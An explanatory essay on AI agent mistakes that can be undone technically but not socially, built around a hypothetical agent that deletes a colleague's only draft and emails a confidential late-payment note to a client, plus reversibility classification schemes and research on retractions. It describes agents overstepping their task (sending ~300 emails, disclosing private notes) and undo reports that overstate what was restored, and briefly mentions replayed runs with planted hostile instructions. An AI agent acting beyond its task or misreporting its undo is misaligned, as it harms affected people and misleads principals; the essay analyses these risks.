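# Actions an AI agent can undo technically but not socially

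## What an agent's mistake changes besides the system

An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions through tools such as a file store, an email account or a web browser, and some of those actions are mistakes. The usual remedy is to reverse them. For example, an administrator can recover a deleted file from a backup or restore a changed permission. The effects on people are harder to reverse. Someone who found the file missing, or read a message they weren't meant to see, may afterwards rely less on whoever they hold responsible. Reversing an action can therefore restore the system but still leave trust, reputation or a working relationship worse than before.

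By late 2026, agents of this kind are ordinary office products. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), connects to email, calendars, Slack and SharePoint, moves files on the user's computer and runs scheduled tasks while the user is away. In September the company added "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) that one early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. An automatic check screens actions that could touch a user's accounts or share information, but OpenAI still warns that the agents "can still make mistakes". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products,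 cautions that verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention, which also applies to saying that an agent "tidies" a folder.

### The shared folder

In a hypothetical case, a project manager at a small design firm asks an agent to tidy the team's shared folder. At four in the afternoon, the agent deletes a file it mistakes for an outdated duplicate, which is a colleague's only draft of a proposal due the next morning. The agent also finds an internal note with a client's name at the top and emails it to that client along with some project papers. The note records that the client paid its last three invoices late and suggests asking for a deposit before the firm takes on more work.

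An hour later the manager notices and tells the agent to put everything back. The agent restores the folder from a snapshot, a stored copy of its earlier state, and deletes the note from the manager's sent mail. Suppose the mail system also recalls the message from the client's inbox. By then the colleague has spent most of the hour searching for the draft, and the client has read the note.

| | Before four o'clock | After the undo |
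|---|---|---|
| The draft | In the folder | In the folder, word for word the same |
| Access to the folder | The whole team | The whole team |
| The note | In the folder only | In the folder only |
| What the colleague knows | The draft is safe where it is | A tool that the manager runs can delete it without warning |
| What the colleague expects | To find work where she left it | To need a private copy |
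| What the colleague feels | At ease about the deadline | Shaken, and annoyed with the manager |
| What the client knows | Nothing of the firm's private opinion | The firm regards it as a late payer and has discussed a deposit |
| What the client expects | Discretion | More notes like this one, and stiffer terms |
| What the client feels | Welcome | Embarrassed, perhaps insulted |

After the undo, the files and permissions match their state before the mistake, but the rest does not. The entries about knowledge are close to certain, since people do not forget on request. The entries about expectations and feelings are guesses about how a plausible colleague and client would react, and a more easy-going pair might not mind.

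Rollback products have the same limit. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes one from the security company Rubrik that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and configurations. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warned that actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. He was talking about technical reach, but the client's opinion of the firm is also outside the firm's control, and so is the colleague's, even though she works there.

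### Principals and affected persons

The manager is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem arises when someone hands a task to another party whose motives differ from their own (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). An AI agent can cause trouble for its principal even without a conflicting motive, because it acts with borrowed authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on who may let software operate an online account, calls that authority "derivative" because the agent acts for the account holder and within the account holder's permission. The client in the example received an email from the manager's address, so in the client's view the firm sent it.

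An affected person is anyone touched by the agent's action, whether or not that person uses the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that an action can affect people other than the delegating user, as when a code change alters a colleague's work or a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it works in, the kind of external action it performs and whose rights that action affects. More people can be affected over time. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, advises organisations to record both what an agent changed and "who relied on it next". In the shared folder, that might be an editor who was waiting for the draft and went home without it.

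The people affected by an agent's mistake may not know at first that an agent is involved. A co-founder of the start-up Plato gave an OpenAI agent access to his email and asked it to arrange an office move. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Business Insider story, the agent sent about 300 emails in a few days to movers, insurers and building managers, often three or four in a row to the same person. The movers eventually realized they were writing to a bot and complained that they could not keep up with its questions. The story mentions no lost files or broken settings, so a technical undo would have had almost nothing to reverse, but the agent had used up the time and patience of people who had never agreed to deal with it.

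### Trust, reputation and relationship

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well or work competently. The colleague who kept her only draft in the shared folder was vulnerable to everyone with permission to delete it, and she left it there because she expected them not to. Trust in this sense is held by an individual and concerns particular matters. The client may still trust the firm to design well but no longer trust it to be discreet. Whether people attribute a breach to poor skill or poor principles matters a good deal for repairing trust. An agent's involvement also makes it less clear who was trusted. The colleague might conclude that the software is unreliable and the manager blameless, or that the manager was careless to let it act on other people's work.

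Reputation is what many people believe about someone, including people who have never dealt with them. It affects dealings between strangers. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets in which AI agents trade, describes reputation as a mechanism that sustains economic relationships when contracts are incomplete and buyers cannot fully judge quality in advance. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls it the "institutional memory" on which large anonymous societies depend. Tomašev and colleagues similarly treat reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets.

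The effect of an agent's mistake depends partly on whose reputation is at stake. *Tempting the Agent* examines the problem that an agent trading under a freely created identity can misbehave, and its controller can then drop that identity and easily start another. The manager can't do this because the email carried the firm's name. Switching to a different agent on Monday would not improve the client's opinion of the firm.

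A relationship consists of the expectations and obligations that parties have towards each other. A client owes a firm payment on time, and the firm owes the client good work and some discretion. Colleagues who share a folder owe each other at least a warning before deleting anything. A mistake creates new obligations and can weaken old ones. The firm now owes the client an explanation, and a client that feels insulted may feel less obliged to pay the next invoice promptly.

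The distinction between trust, reputation and relationships matters because they don't always rise and fall together. If the client is offended and tells nobody, its trust falls but the firm's reputation stays the same. If the client finds the note funny and repeats the story at a trade dinner, its own trust may survive while a dozen strangers think less of the firm. A client bound by contract for another year may keep working with the firm while trusting it very little, and ask for everything in writing. A phone call from the manager could put things right with the client without reaching the people at the dinner.

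### A weak and a strong sense of "irreversible"

"You can't undo that socially" may mean either of two things, and the evidence needed for them is very different.

An action is socially irreversible in the weak sense if the technical undo alone leaves trust, reputation or a relationship worse than before. A technical undo is any operation that returns the system to its earlier state, or close to it; engineers grade these operations by how much they restore. An action is socially irreversible in the strong sense if no available repair, technical or social, restores the trust, reputation or relationship. The strong sense implies the weak one, because the undo is one of the available repairs, but the reverse does not hold.

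At five o'clock the colleague has her draft back but trusts the manager less than she did at four, so the weak claim holds. Suppose the manager then walks over, explains what happened, apologises, helps her finish the proposal that evening and changes the agent's settings so that it can no longer delete files. She keeps private copies for a few weeks, then goes back to leaving her only draft in the shared folder. Her trust has returned, so the strong claim was false of this mistake all along. Because the story is invented, it shows only that the weak claim can be true when the strong claim is false. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people recover in this way.

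The strong claim depends heavily on what "back" means. The sensible measure is whether the person is as willing to rely on the other as before, whatever they remember. If "back" meant that everyone's mind returned to its state at 3:59, every mistake that anybody noticed would be strongly irreversible, and the claim would be true but useless. Even on the sensible measure, the strong claim is hard to establish. If the client takes its business elsewhere, the firm either tried no repairs or tried ones that failed, and a repair it didn't try might have worked.

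The weak claim is easier to support, but it does not imply that the undo was pointless, because it only compares the situation after the undo with the situation before the mistake. The colleague is far better off with her draft than without it, and any apology would sound thin while the file was still missing. The claim also does not hold for every mistake. If she had been in a meeting from four to five, she would have come back to an intact folder and trusted the manager as much as before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collects 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files, found that the affected user remained unaware in 8% of them. Whether the principal should tell such a person anyway is an ethical question, and telling her would put some trust at risk.

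Social irreversibility in the weak sense therefore depends on who noticed as well as on the type of action, which limits what technical counts can show. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example. The analysis looked at each call in isolation. Such a count could treat a deletion from a folder with good backups as reversible, and it would not include the colleague's lost hour.

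### Why the undo and the repair are separate acts

Whoever undoes a change to a system can check the result by comparing the folder with the snapshot, and nobody else needs to agree or even know. Trust repair, which covers anything done after a breach to raise trust again, cannot succeed in private. The manager can offer an explanation, but only the colleague can decide to rely on the manager again, and she may take weeks to do so. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by technical reversibility, acknowledges in passing that readers may still know what a deleted public message said.

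Different audiences also want different information about a mistake. Writing about accountability in general, Shi and DiFranzo argue that developers need the detailed record of what the agent did, whereas an affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. An operator can hold a complete technical trace while the affected person has received no notice. In the shared folder case, the manager wants to know which files the agent touched. The colleague wants to know whether the restored draft is the latest version and whether this will happen again. The client, who has no interest in the folder, wants to know who wrote the note, whether the firm really thinks that, and who else has seen it.

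A thorough technical undo can even make the social damage harder to repair. Deleting the note from the sent mail made the manager's account look as it had before, but it also removed the firm's record of what the client received. If the client calls on Monday and someone checks the sent mail and truthfully says the message isn't there, the client will probably suspect a cover-up, and the firm will have to explain the deletion as well as the note.

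## What a technical undo restores

Database engineers had to handle half-finished work decades before AI agents existed. A conventional database transaction is all or nothing. The database hides the transaction's changes from other users until the transaction finishes, and discards them if it fails. A job that runs for hours as a single transaction can delay shorter jobs by holding resources they need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Each small transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or it runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution".

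Suppose the design firm orders a brochure in three steps: it reserves a slot on a press, buys paper and books a courier. If no courier is free, the system returns the paper and then releases the slot. The paper merchant may keep a restocking fee, though, and another customer who wanted the slot an hour ago has gone to a different printer. The saga has cancelled the order but has not brought back the earlier state, because other people could see and act on each step before the whole job was done.

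A restoration is a technical undo that brings back the exact earlier state. A compensation, in the software sense, is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it.

### Inverse, compensation or neither

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply these ideas to an agent whose user changes their mind halfway through a task. They divide the agent's state into two layers. The epistemic state, E, is what the agent has read and worked out so far, and one can always cut it back by shortening the agent's context. The world state, W, consists of the changes that the agent's actions have made outside. Every action then falls into one of four classes according to its effect on W:

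- Idempotent (I): the action leaves W alone, as reading a file does. Formally, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), so doing it twice is the same as doing it once.
- Reversible (R): there is an inverse action a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id. Creating a file and then deleting it is an example.
- Compensable (K): there is no exact inverse, but a compensating action comp(a) leaves W acceptable under the user's new instructions. One can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket and pay the fee.
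- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data that has no backup.

The sign ∘ means "after", so the action on its right runs first, and id is the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Some actions that fit the formula for class I don't belong to the class. For example, switching a setting on twice has the same result as switching it on once, but the first switch changes the world. In practice, an action belongs to class I if it leaves W unchanged.

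When a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, a class I action needs no undo, and a class R action requires only running its inverse. A class K action always carries some penalty, however good the planner is. A class X action prevents the agent from fully satisfying the new instruction. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility".

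The paper's algorithm scans the agent's history for the earliest K or X action that clashes with the new instruction, rolls back to just before it, compensates and plans again from there. In one test, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight earlier steps and compensated one. Across 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a total that includes the comparison methods, the algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of the result. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a difference within statistical noise. The algorithm discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, against 11.41 for the full restart. Compensation therefore works well for the paper's purpose, which is to satisfy the user. The tools were simulated, so nobody received the emails. The model that graded the results checked email bodies, bookings and payment amounts.

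### Working out the reversibility ratio

The same paper summarises a task T by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that fall into the first two classes:

ρ(T) = |{a ∈ A_T : class(a) ∈ {I, R}}| / |A_T|

Here A_T is the set of tools available for the task, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. An agent at the design firm might have these eight tools:

| Tool | Class | Reason |
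|---|---|---|
| Read a file | I | Changes nothing |
| Search the mailbox | I | Changes nothing |
| Check the calendar | I | Changes nothing |
| Create a file | R | Delete it |
| Rename a file | R | Restore the old name |
| Send an email | K | Send a correction |
| Book a courier | K | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Delete a file with no backup | X | Nothing brings it back |

Five of the eight are in class I or R, so ρ = 5/8 = 0.625. If the firm starts taking snapshots of the folder, deletion moves from X to R and the ratio rises to 6/8 = 0.75. That increase reflects a real improvement, but the firm could also raise the ratio by adding a tool that looks up the weather, which would not help anyone who receives a mistaken email.

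Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will contain at least (1 − ρ) · n actions that cause an unavoidable loss once they conflict with a new instruction. With ρ = 0.75 and 40 actions, that is at least ten. The inference holds only if the agent calls its tools about equally often, because ρ describes the actions available to an agent and gives little information about which ones it took. An agent that reads 38 files and sends two emails has taken two such actions, while the agent that sent some 300 emails about an office move had taken hundreds, regardless of what other tools it had.

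### Five classes and three requirements

*Can You Undo It?* offers a finer scale, with a suggested rule for each class about how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
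| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or compensates the effect, as with disclosure | Never act alone |

A call has the highest class that applies to any of its effects, and a tool the system does not recognise counts as R4.

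Exact restoration (R1) has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The principal must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The first requirement isn't enough on its own, because an audit log may record what a setting used to be without giving anyone the power to change it back.

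In the shared-folder case, the snapshot met the first requirement and the manager's own permissions met the second. Whether the third was met depended on timing, because nobody had looked for the draft a minute after the deletion, but the colleague looked soon afterwards. The phrase "outside its control" in the definition of R1 seems to cover her, although she works at the firm. A classifier has to assign the class before the call, so an R1 label is partly a prediction that the undo will happen before anybody looks.

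A firm can lower the class of some actions by preparing for them. For example, an edit to a private file can count as R1 if the system confirms, before the agent makes the edit, that it has saved a copy of the file. If the save fails, the edit keeps its original class. A saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

### How well the labels hold up

The study applied its scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. It labelled 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half were labelled irreversible (R4) and about one in seven exactly restorable (R1). These are draft labels made with AI assistance. The study counted available tools, while Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8% came from counting the calls that agents actually made.

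Shaad Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft label in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and were lower in six. Agreement was lowest among the 31 tools labelled R1. Only one kept that label, while 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Sufi made most of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches, so the study rightly does not treat the result as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy. The paper attributes the disagreements to differing assumptions about whether outsiders would observe a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures.

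Tests on real software found similar gaps even with nobody else involved. In Git, a system that stores successive versions of files, a standard command for taking back a saved version was run in the middle of a merge. It restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and restored nothing from a rich-text editor in any of them. A label based only on the action's name, "close tab", therefore can't show how much of the user's text can be recovered.

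The study also tested whether such labels would reduce needless requests for approval. It replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and counted how often different rules would have paused them. One simple rule separated reading from writing. The study's own guard also tracked what the agent had read, and treated any later call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list. The finer classes did not reduce interruptions. Over the 1,209 benign runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run in both cases.

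The guard did better on runs with planted hostile instructions. It would have paused all 29 successful attacks that could be tied to a particular action, while the simple rule would have paused 18. The whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. With those visits counted as ordinary reading, the guard would also have paused only 18. A replay also can't show what a person would have done when asked, or what the agent would have done next.

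The paper reports other limits. The recovery tests used invented text on local machines, and the design excluded outside observers instead of measuring what they saw. The evidence does not show that the labels are accurate across the registry or that using them reduces harm. The lack of outside observers matters most here because the third requirement for exact restoration is about them.

### When the undo erases someone else's work

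An undo can restore the earlier state perfectly and still do damage, because other people keep working after the mistake. *Can You Undo It?* tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file, which a second person had sometimes edited afterwards. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy worked when nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. When somebody had, it erased their changes every time. A more cautious method restored the file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it unchanged for a human to sort out.

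The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the current file as it was.

The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row, returning the database to exactly its state before the agent acted. In Git, a contributor saved a version after the agent did, so an undo that removed the latest version removed the contributor's and left the agent's in the project history, though the contributor's file survived on disk. In both cases, a guard that checked for later changes prevented the loss by blocking the undo.

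The formula exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id assumes that nothing happens between an action a and its inverse, so it does not cover the case where a colleague makes a change b in between. The sequence is then exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(b) ∘ exec(a), and it should leave only the effect of b. Restoring a snapshot from before a would also erase b.

At the design firm, the agent restored the whole folder an hour after the deletion. If the colleague had given up her search after twenty minutes and begun a new draft there, the restoration would have erased it, along with any edits others on the team had made since four o'clock. Someone unaffected by the original mistake could lose an hour's work this way, and the restored folder would still match the snapshot perfectly. Anyone checking an undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

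### One email, two classes

The two schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues use it as their first example of a compensable action, since the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* does not discuss email specifically, but its rule assigns R4 to any intended delivery of content to outsiders, even if someone can delete the stored message, so an email to a client would be R4. The agent's mistake therefore has a known remedy with some downside under the first scheme, while under the second the agent should never have sent the message without permission.

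The two classifications are consistent because they count different things as the state. The state can be written as a pair (M, B), where M is the contents of the mail system and B is what people outside it have seen. Neither paper uses this notation. Sending a message adds an entry to M and, once somebody reads it, something to B. Deleting every copy returns M to its earlier value, so if M were the whole state, deletion would be an exact inverse of sending. A correction adds a second entry to M and a second item to B. Neither deletion nor correction removes anything from B, because people keep what they have learned.

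The compensable class allows readers to be counted as part of the world state, but its only test is whether the result is acceptable under the user's instructions. What a reader knows therefore matters only if those instructions make it matter. In *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration is impossible once an outsider has seen the change, whether or not the principal minds.

Other papers on agents also disagree about whether a later message can compensate for one already sent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and illustrates the limits of compensation with "an email sent cannot be unsent". *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists an erroneous notification among the actions that a cancellation message can counterbalance. *Always-On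 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It includes commitments and outside effects in what an agent must track, so that each can be traced to the record that authorised it. That would include the fact that the firm emailed the client, but not how the client interpreted the email. The paper's survey of 435 works found more research on storing and retrieving state than on recovering it.

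Neither label suits every email. If the agent gives a client the wrong time for a meeting and corrects it within five minutes, the client ends up with the right time and one extra email. "Compensable" describes that well, and R4 seems too strict. But no correction makes it acceptable that the client has read the note about late payment, so by the first scheme's definition that message belongs in class X. The class depends on what the message contains and who reads it, so a single label on the "send email" tool cannot be right for every message. Where nobody can check the content first, R4 is the safer default, because a mistaken R4 only adds a request for approval, while a mistaken K may lose the client.

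However, treating every outward effect as irreversible means that a single one can block a call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the confidence in its label. A compensation scores w · (1 − w_loss), where w_loss represents a residue such as a cancellation fee. With w = 0.95 and w_loss = 0.1, the score is 0.855. An external side effect scores zero. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, and the gate refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

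In a simulated shop, the gate blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods most often, though customers may well have asked for them. Average task scores there fell for five of the six models tested. These results show that a system that refuses every action affecting an outsider will refuse a good deal of ordinary business. The scores don't measure the harm prevented, so they can't show whether the refusals did more good than harm.

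R4 is also not social irreversibility in the strong sense, because none of these schemes covers whether an explanation or an apology could restore the client's trust.

### Notifications that don't count

*Can You Undo It?* takes outside observers into account, with one large exception. When a tool changes a record and automatically notifies people, as many tools do, the study classifies the change by how recoverable the record is and ignores the incidental notification. Suppose an agent closes a task on a project board by mistake, and the board emails everyone who follows that task. Someone can reopen the task with one click, so the change may sit low on the scale. But the followers have already read that the work is finished, and reopening the task sends them a second email.

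The convention is practical because office software notifies someone about almost everything. If each notice counted as a disclosure, a large part of the scale would fall into R4 and no longer be useful as a guide. But the notice is often the only part of the change that an affected person sees. If a follower cancels a freelancer's booking because of the first email, the second email doesn't get the freelancer back. The study acknowledges that reviewers who count notifications will assign higher classes, and it calls for clearer guidance on where incidental notice ends and intended disclosure begins. A workable addition would be to keep the class as it is and separately list the people the change notified, so that the principal knows whom to contact after an undo.

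### Undo buttons that promise too much

The person who presses "undo" usually learns what happened from the screen. Yang and colleagues argue that an interface must not present an undo as complete when it isn't. Their prototype, TaskVM, supervises agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore, marks the effects it can't compensate automatically, and locks irreversible items with a badge that explains why. It also shows changes that other people have made in the meantime as conflicts for the user to settle. TaskVM doesn't treat a cancellation message as a true rollback, even when the cancellation succeeds, because the message has effects of its own and may leave traces in other systems.

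Yang and colleagues compared the TaskVM prototype with a chat interface in a study of 37 people, who supervised recordings of the same agent behaviour in both. Eleven participants used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two used it a total of four times with the chat. Thirteen of the 17 rollbacks came in tasks where participants had not been asked to use it. Participants also rated their trust in the agent higher with TaskVM, at 5.54 on a seven-point scale against 4.36. The two interfaces differed in many ways, including editable task goals and independent checks of the result, so the study doesn't show that the honest labels caused the gain. It measured the trust of the person supervising the agent, and nobody played a client or colleague harmed by a mistake.

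People's frequent use of rollback makes accuracy more important, because they will also rely on what it reports. In automated tests, the prototype restored the protected earlier state in only four of six trials, while the two comparison agents restored it in none of eight. Kang and colleagues likewise describe the reverse sequence that their gate finds as a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". Where a system has only identified a possible inverse action, the interface should therefore offer to attempt it and report the result only after checking.

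To report accurately at five o'clock, the agent would have had to tell the design firm's manager that it had restored the draft and recalled the email from the client's inbox, but that the client might already have read the email. If it had reported only that all changes had been reversed, that would have been true of the folder, but the manager would have had no reason to phone the client.

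## What people have learned cannot be rolled back

The manager has a reason to phone the client because no operation on a mailbox changes what the client has read. The argument behind that statement has three premises:

1. An action that people notice changes the system and also changes what those people believe.
2. The undo operates on the system alone.
3. People remember the action, and often see the undo as well.

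If all of these hold, the undo restores the system to its original state but leaves people with different beliefs than they had before the action. The pair used earlier for a sent email can describe any action, with S as the state of the system and B as what observers believe. The action turns (S₀, B₀) into (S₁, B₁). The undo turns S₁ back into S₀, but observers also learn from the undo, so their beliefs change from B₁ to B₂. In the email example, B₁ includes what the client learned about the firm's opinion of the client's payment habits, and B₂ adds that the firm tried to take the message back.

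The conclusion is only that B₂ differs from B₀. Whether trust is lower depends on what people believed at the start. Suppose the colleague used to think there was a 1% chance each month of losing a draft from the shared folder, and that she would need ten hours to rewrite it. Her expected loss was 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes a month. After the incident she puts the chance at 5%, but she has seen that a lost draft can be restored within an hour, so her expected loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 hours, or three minutes a month. On these invented figures, the folder now looks safer to her. If she had always assumed that backups existed, her expected loss would have been 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 hours, and the incident would have made it five times larger. The calculation leaves out her annoyance and any suspicion that the manager was careless.

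### Where the argument can fail

If nobody notices the action, nobody's beliefs change, and the undo is complete for the time being. The recorded file incidents suggest that this sometimes happens, since a small share of the users were unaware. But a user may still find out later from a log or a colleague, and she then learns both that the file disappeared and that someone restored it without telling her.

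People also forget, so a year later the colleague may not remember the incident, and her habits may have returned to normal without any repair. But people can forget the wrong thing. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled studies of messages that came with a reason to distrust them. Under some conditions the messages became more persuasive over time, and this happened more when people learned the reason for distrust after the message. A reader may similarly remember an accusation longer than its withdrawal. If the accusation stays on a website, new readers can find it even after the early ones have forgotten it.

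A correction can also persuade people, so that they remember what they read but no longer believe it, and their willingness to rely on the other person may return in full. This is the most important exception, because it would make many mistakes socially reversible in the strong sense, even though the undo alone would not. But it applies only to false beliefs. The client's new belief that the firm regards it as a late payer is true, and so is the colleague's belief that the manager's agent can delete her work, so an honest correction can add context to those beliefs but can't remove them.

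### What retractions leave behind

Psychologists have measured how much of a false belief survives once people learn that it had no basis. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones in 25 pairs. The experimenters told each participant that they had got 24, 17 or 10 right, regardless of their answers, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance and did not reflect ability. Participants given the high score still rated their own performance and ability more highly than participants given the low score rated theirs.

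In a second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing made the same error about the person they had watched. Psychologists call this effect belief perseverance. A bystander who sees an accusation and then its withdrawal is more like these observers than like the test-takers. A fuller debriefing, which described how such impressions survive, generally corrected the test-takers' views of themselves.

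Even a denial can do some damage. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues showed people headlines that asserted wrongdoing by political candidates, asked whether it had occurred, or denied it, along with neutral headlines. Assertions did the most harm, but questions and, to a lesser extent, denials also left readers with worse impressions than neutral headlines did. Someone who corrects an accusation therefore has to consider who has already heard it. If the firm wrote to every client to say that it does not regard them as late payers, it would give most of them an idea they had never had.

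The standard test of retracted information uses a story about a warehouse fire. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had participants read a series of reports, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet. A later report said the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as what might have caused the explosions, many still drew on the paint and gas, even though they could report the correction. Participants relied on the false report as much when the correction came immediately after it as when it came later. Even a fast undo tool may therefore act too late if someone has already read the message. In a 2012 review of such studies, *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues concluded that a retraction at most halves the number of references people make to the false information.

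Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, agree that corrections help and usually leave something behind. They disagree widely about how much.

| Meta-analysis | Material | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), *Debunking* | 52 samples, 6,878 people | Debunking had a large effect (d = 1.14 to 1.33), but so did the misinformation that survived it (d = 0.75 to 1.06) |
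| Walter and Murphy (2018), *How to Unring the Bell* | 65 studies, 23,604 people | Corrections had a moderate effect on belief (r = 0.35), weaker for real-world misinformation (0.14) than for invented material (0.48) |
| Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* | 32 studies, 6,527 people | A very small influence remained after correction (r = −0.05, p = 0.045) |

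Here d is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and r is a correlation. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a d of about 0.1, so the remaining effect Walter and Tukachinsky found is less than a seventh of the smallest that Chan and colleagues reported. The two analyses pooled different experiments, and it would be unwise to treat either figure as the share of belief that remains after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well after a delay, which fits poorly with Johnson and Seifert's result on timing. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, which is a reason for the firm to write to its client directly.

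Research on real fact-checks, rather than laboratory stories, is more encouraging. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

Most of these studies measured belief in facts. The evidence is mixed on whether corrections also repair judgements about people, such as trust and reputation. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson gave participants false negative information about fictional politicians and corrected it at once. Participants accepted the correction but still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim. In *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020), however, Ecker and Rodricks found that retracted allegations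 had no lasting effect on the impressions people stated openly. Unlike a real client, participants in both studies had no history with the person they judged and little reason to care. These differences could make a correction either easier or harder for a client to believe.

### Why an explanation does better than a deletion

Johnson and Seifert also told some participants both that the closet was empty and that investigators had found evidence of arson. These participants relied less on the paint and gas than those who learned only that the closet was empty. The usual explanation is that people build a causal account of an event as they read. Removing the paint and gas leaves the explosions unexplained, so the discarded cause is still the best one available when somebody asks about them. Arson provides a replacement. In Walter and Murphy's pooled results, corrections that offered a coherent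 alternative also had a stronger effect (r = 0.55) than fact-checks (0.25) or appeals to a source's credibility (0.14).

Deleting a message gives readers even less information than a bare retraction, because it includes no reason. Even a perfectly logical reader would often be left uncertain. Suppose a reader thought there was a 5% chance that a developer had behaved badly, then raised it to 40% after reading an accusation that was later deleted. If people delete false accusations twice as often as true ones, the odds fall from 40:60 to 20:60, and the reader should now put the chance at 25%. It would return to 5% only if people deleted false accusations nearly 13 times as often as true ones. That ratio seems unlikely, because people also delete true statements after a lawyer's letter or out of simple regret.

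Asking the client to "please ignore our last email" has the same weakness. The client is left to guess why the firm keeps notes on its customers, and the most likely guess is unflattering. The manager could explain, if it is true, that the firm reviews payment dates before every large order and that a software agent sent the file without anyone checking it. That would account for both the note and its delivery, but the client would still remember the word "late".

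### When everyone knows that everyone knows

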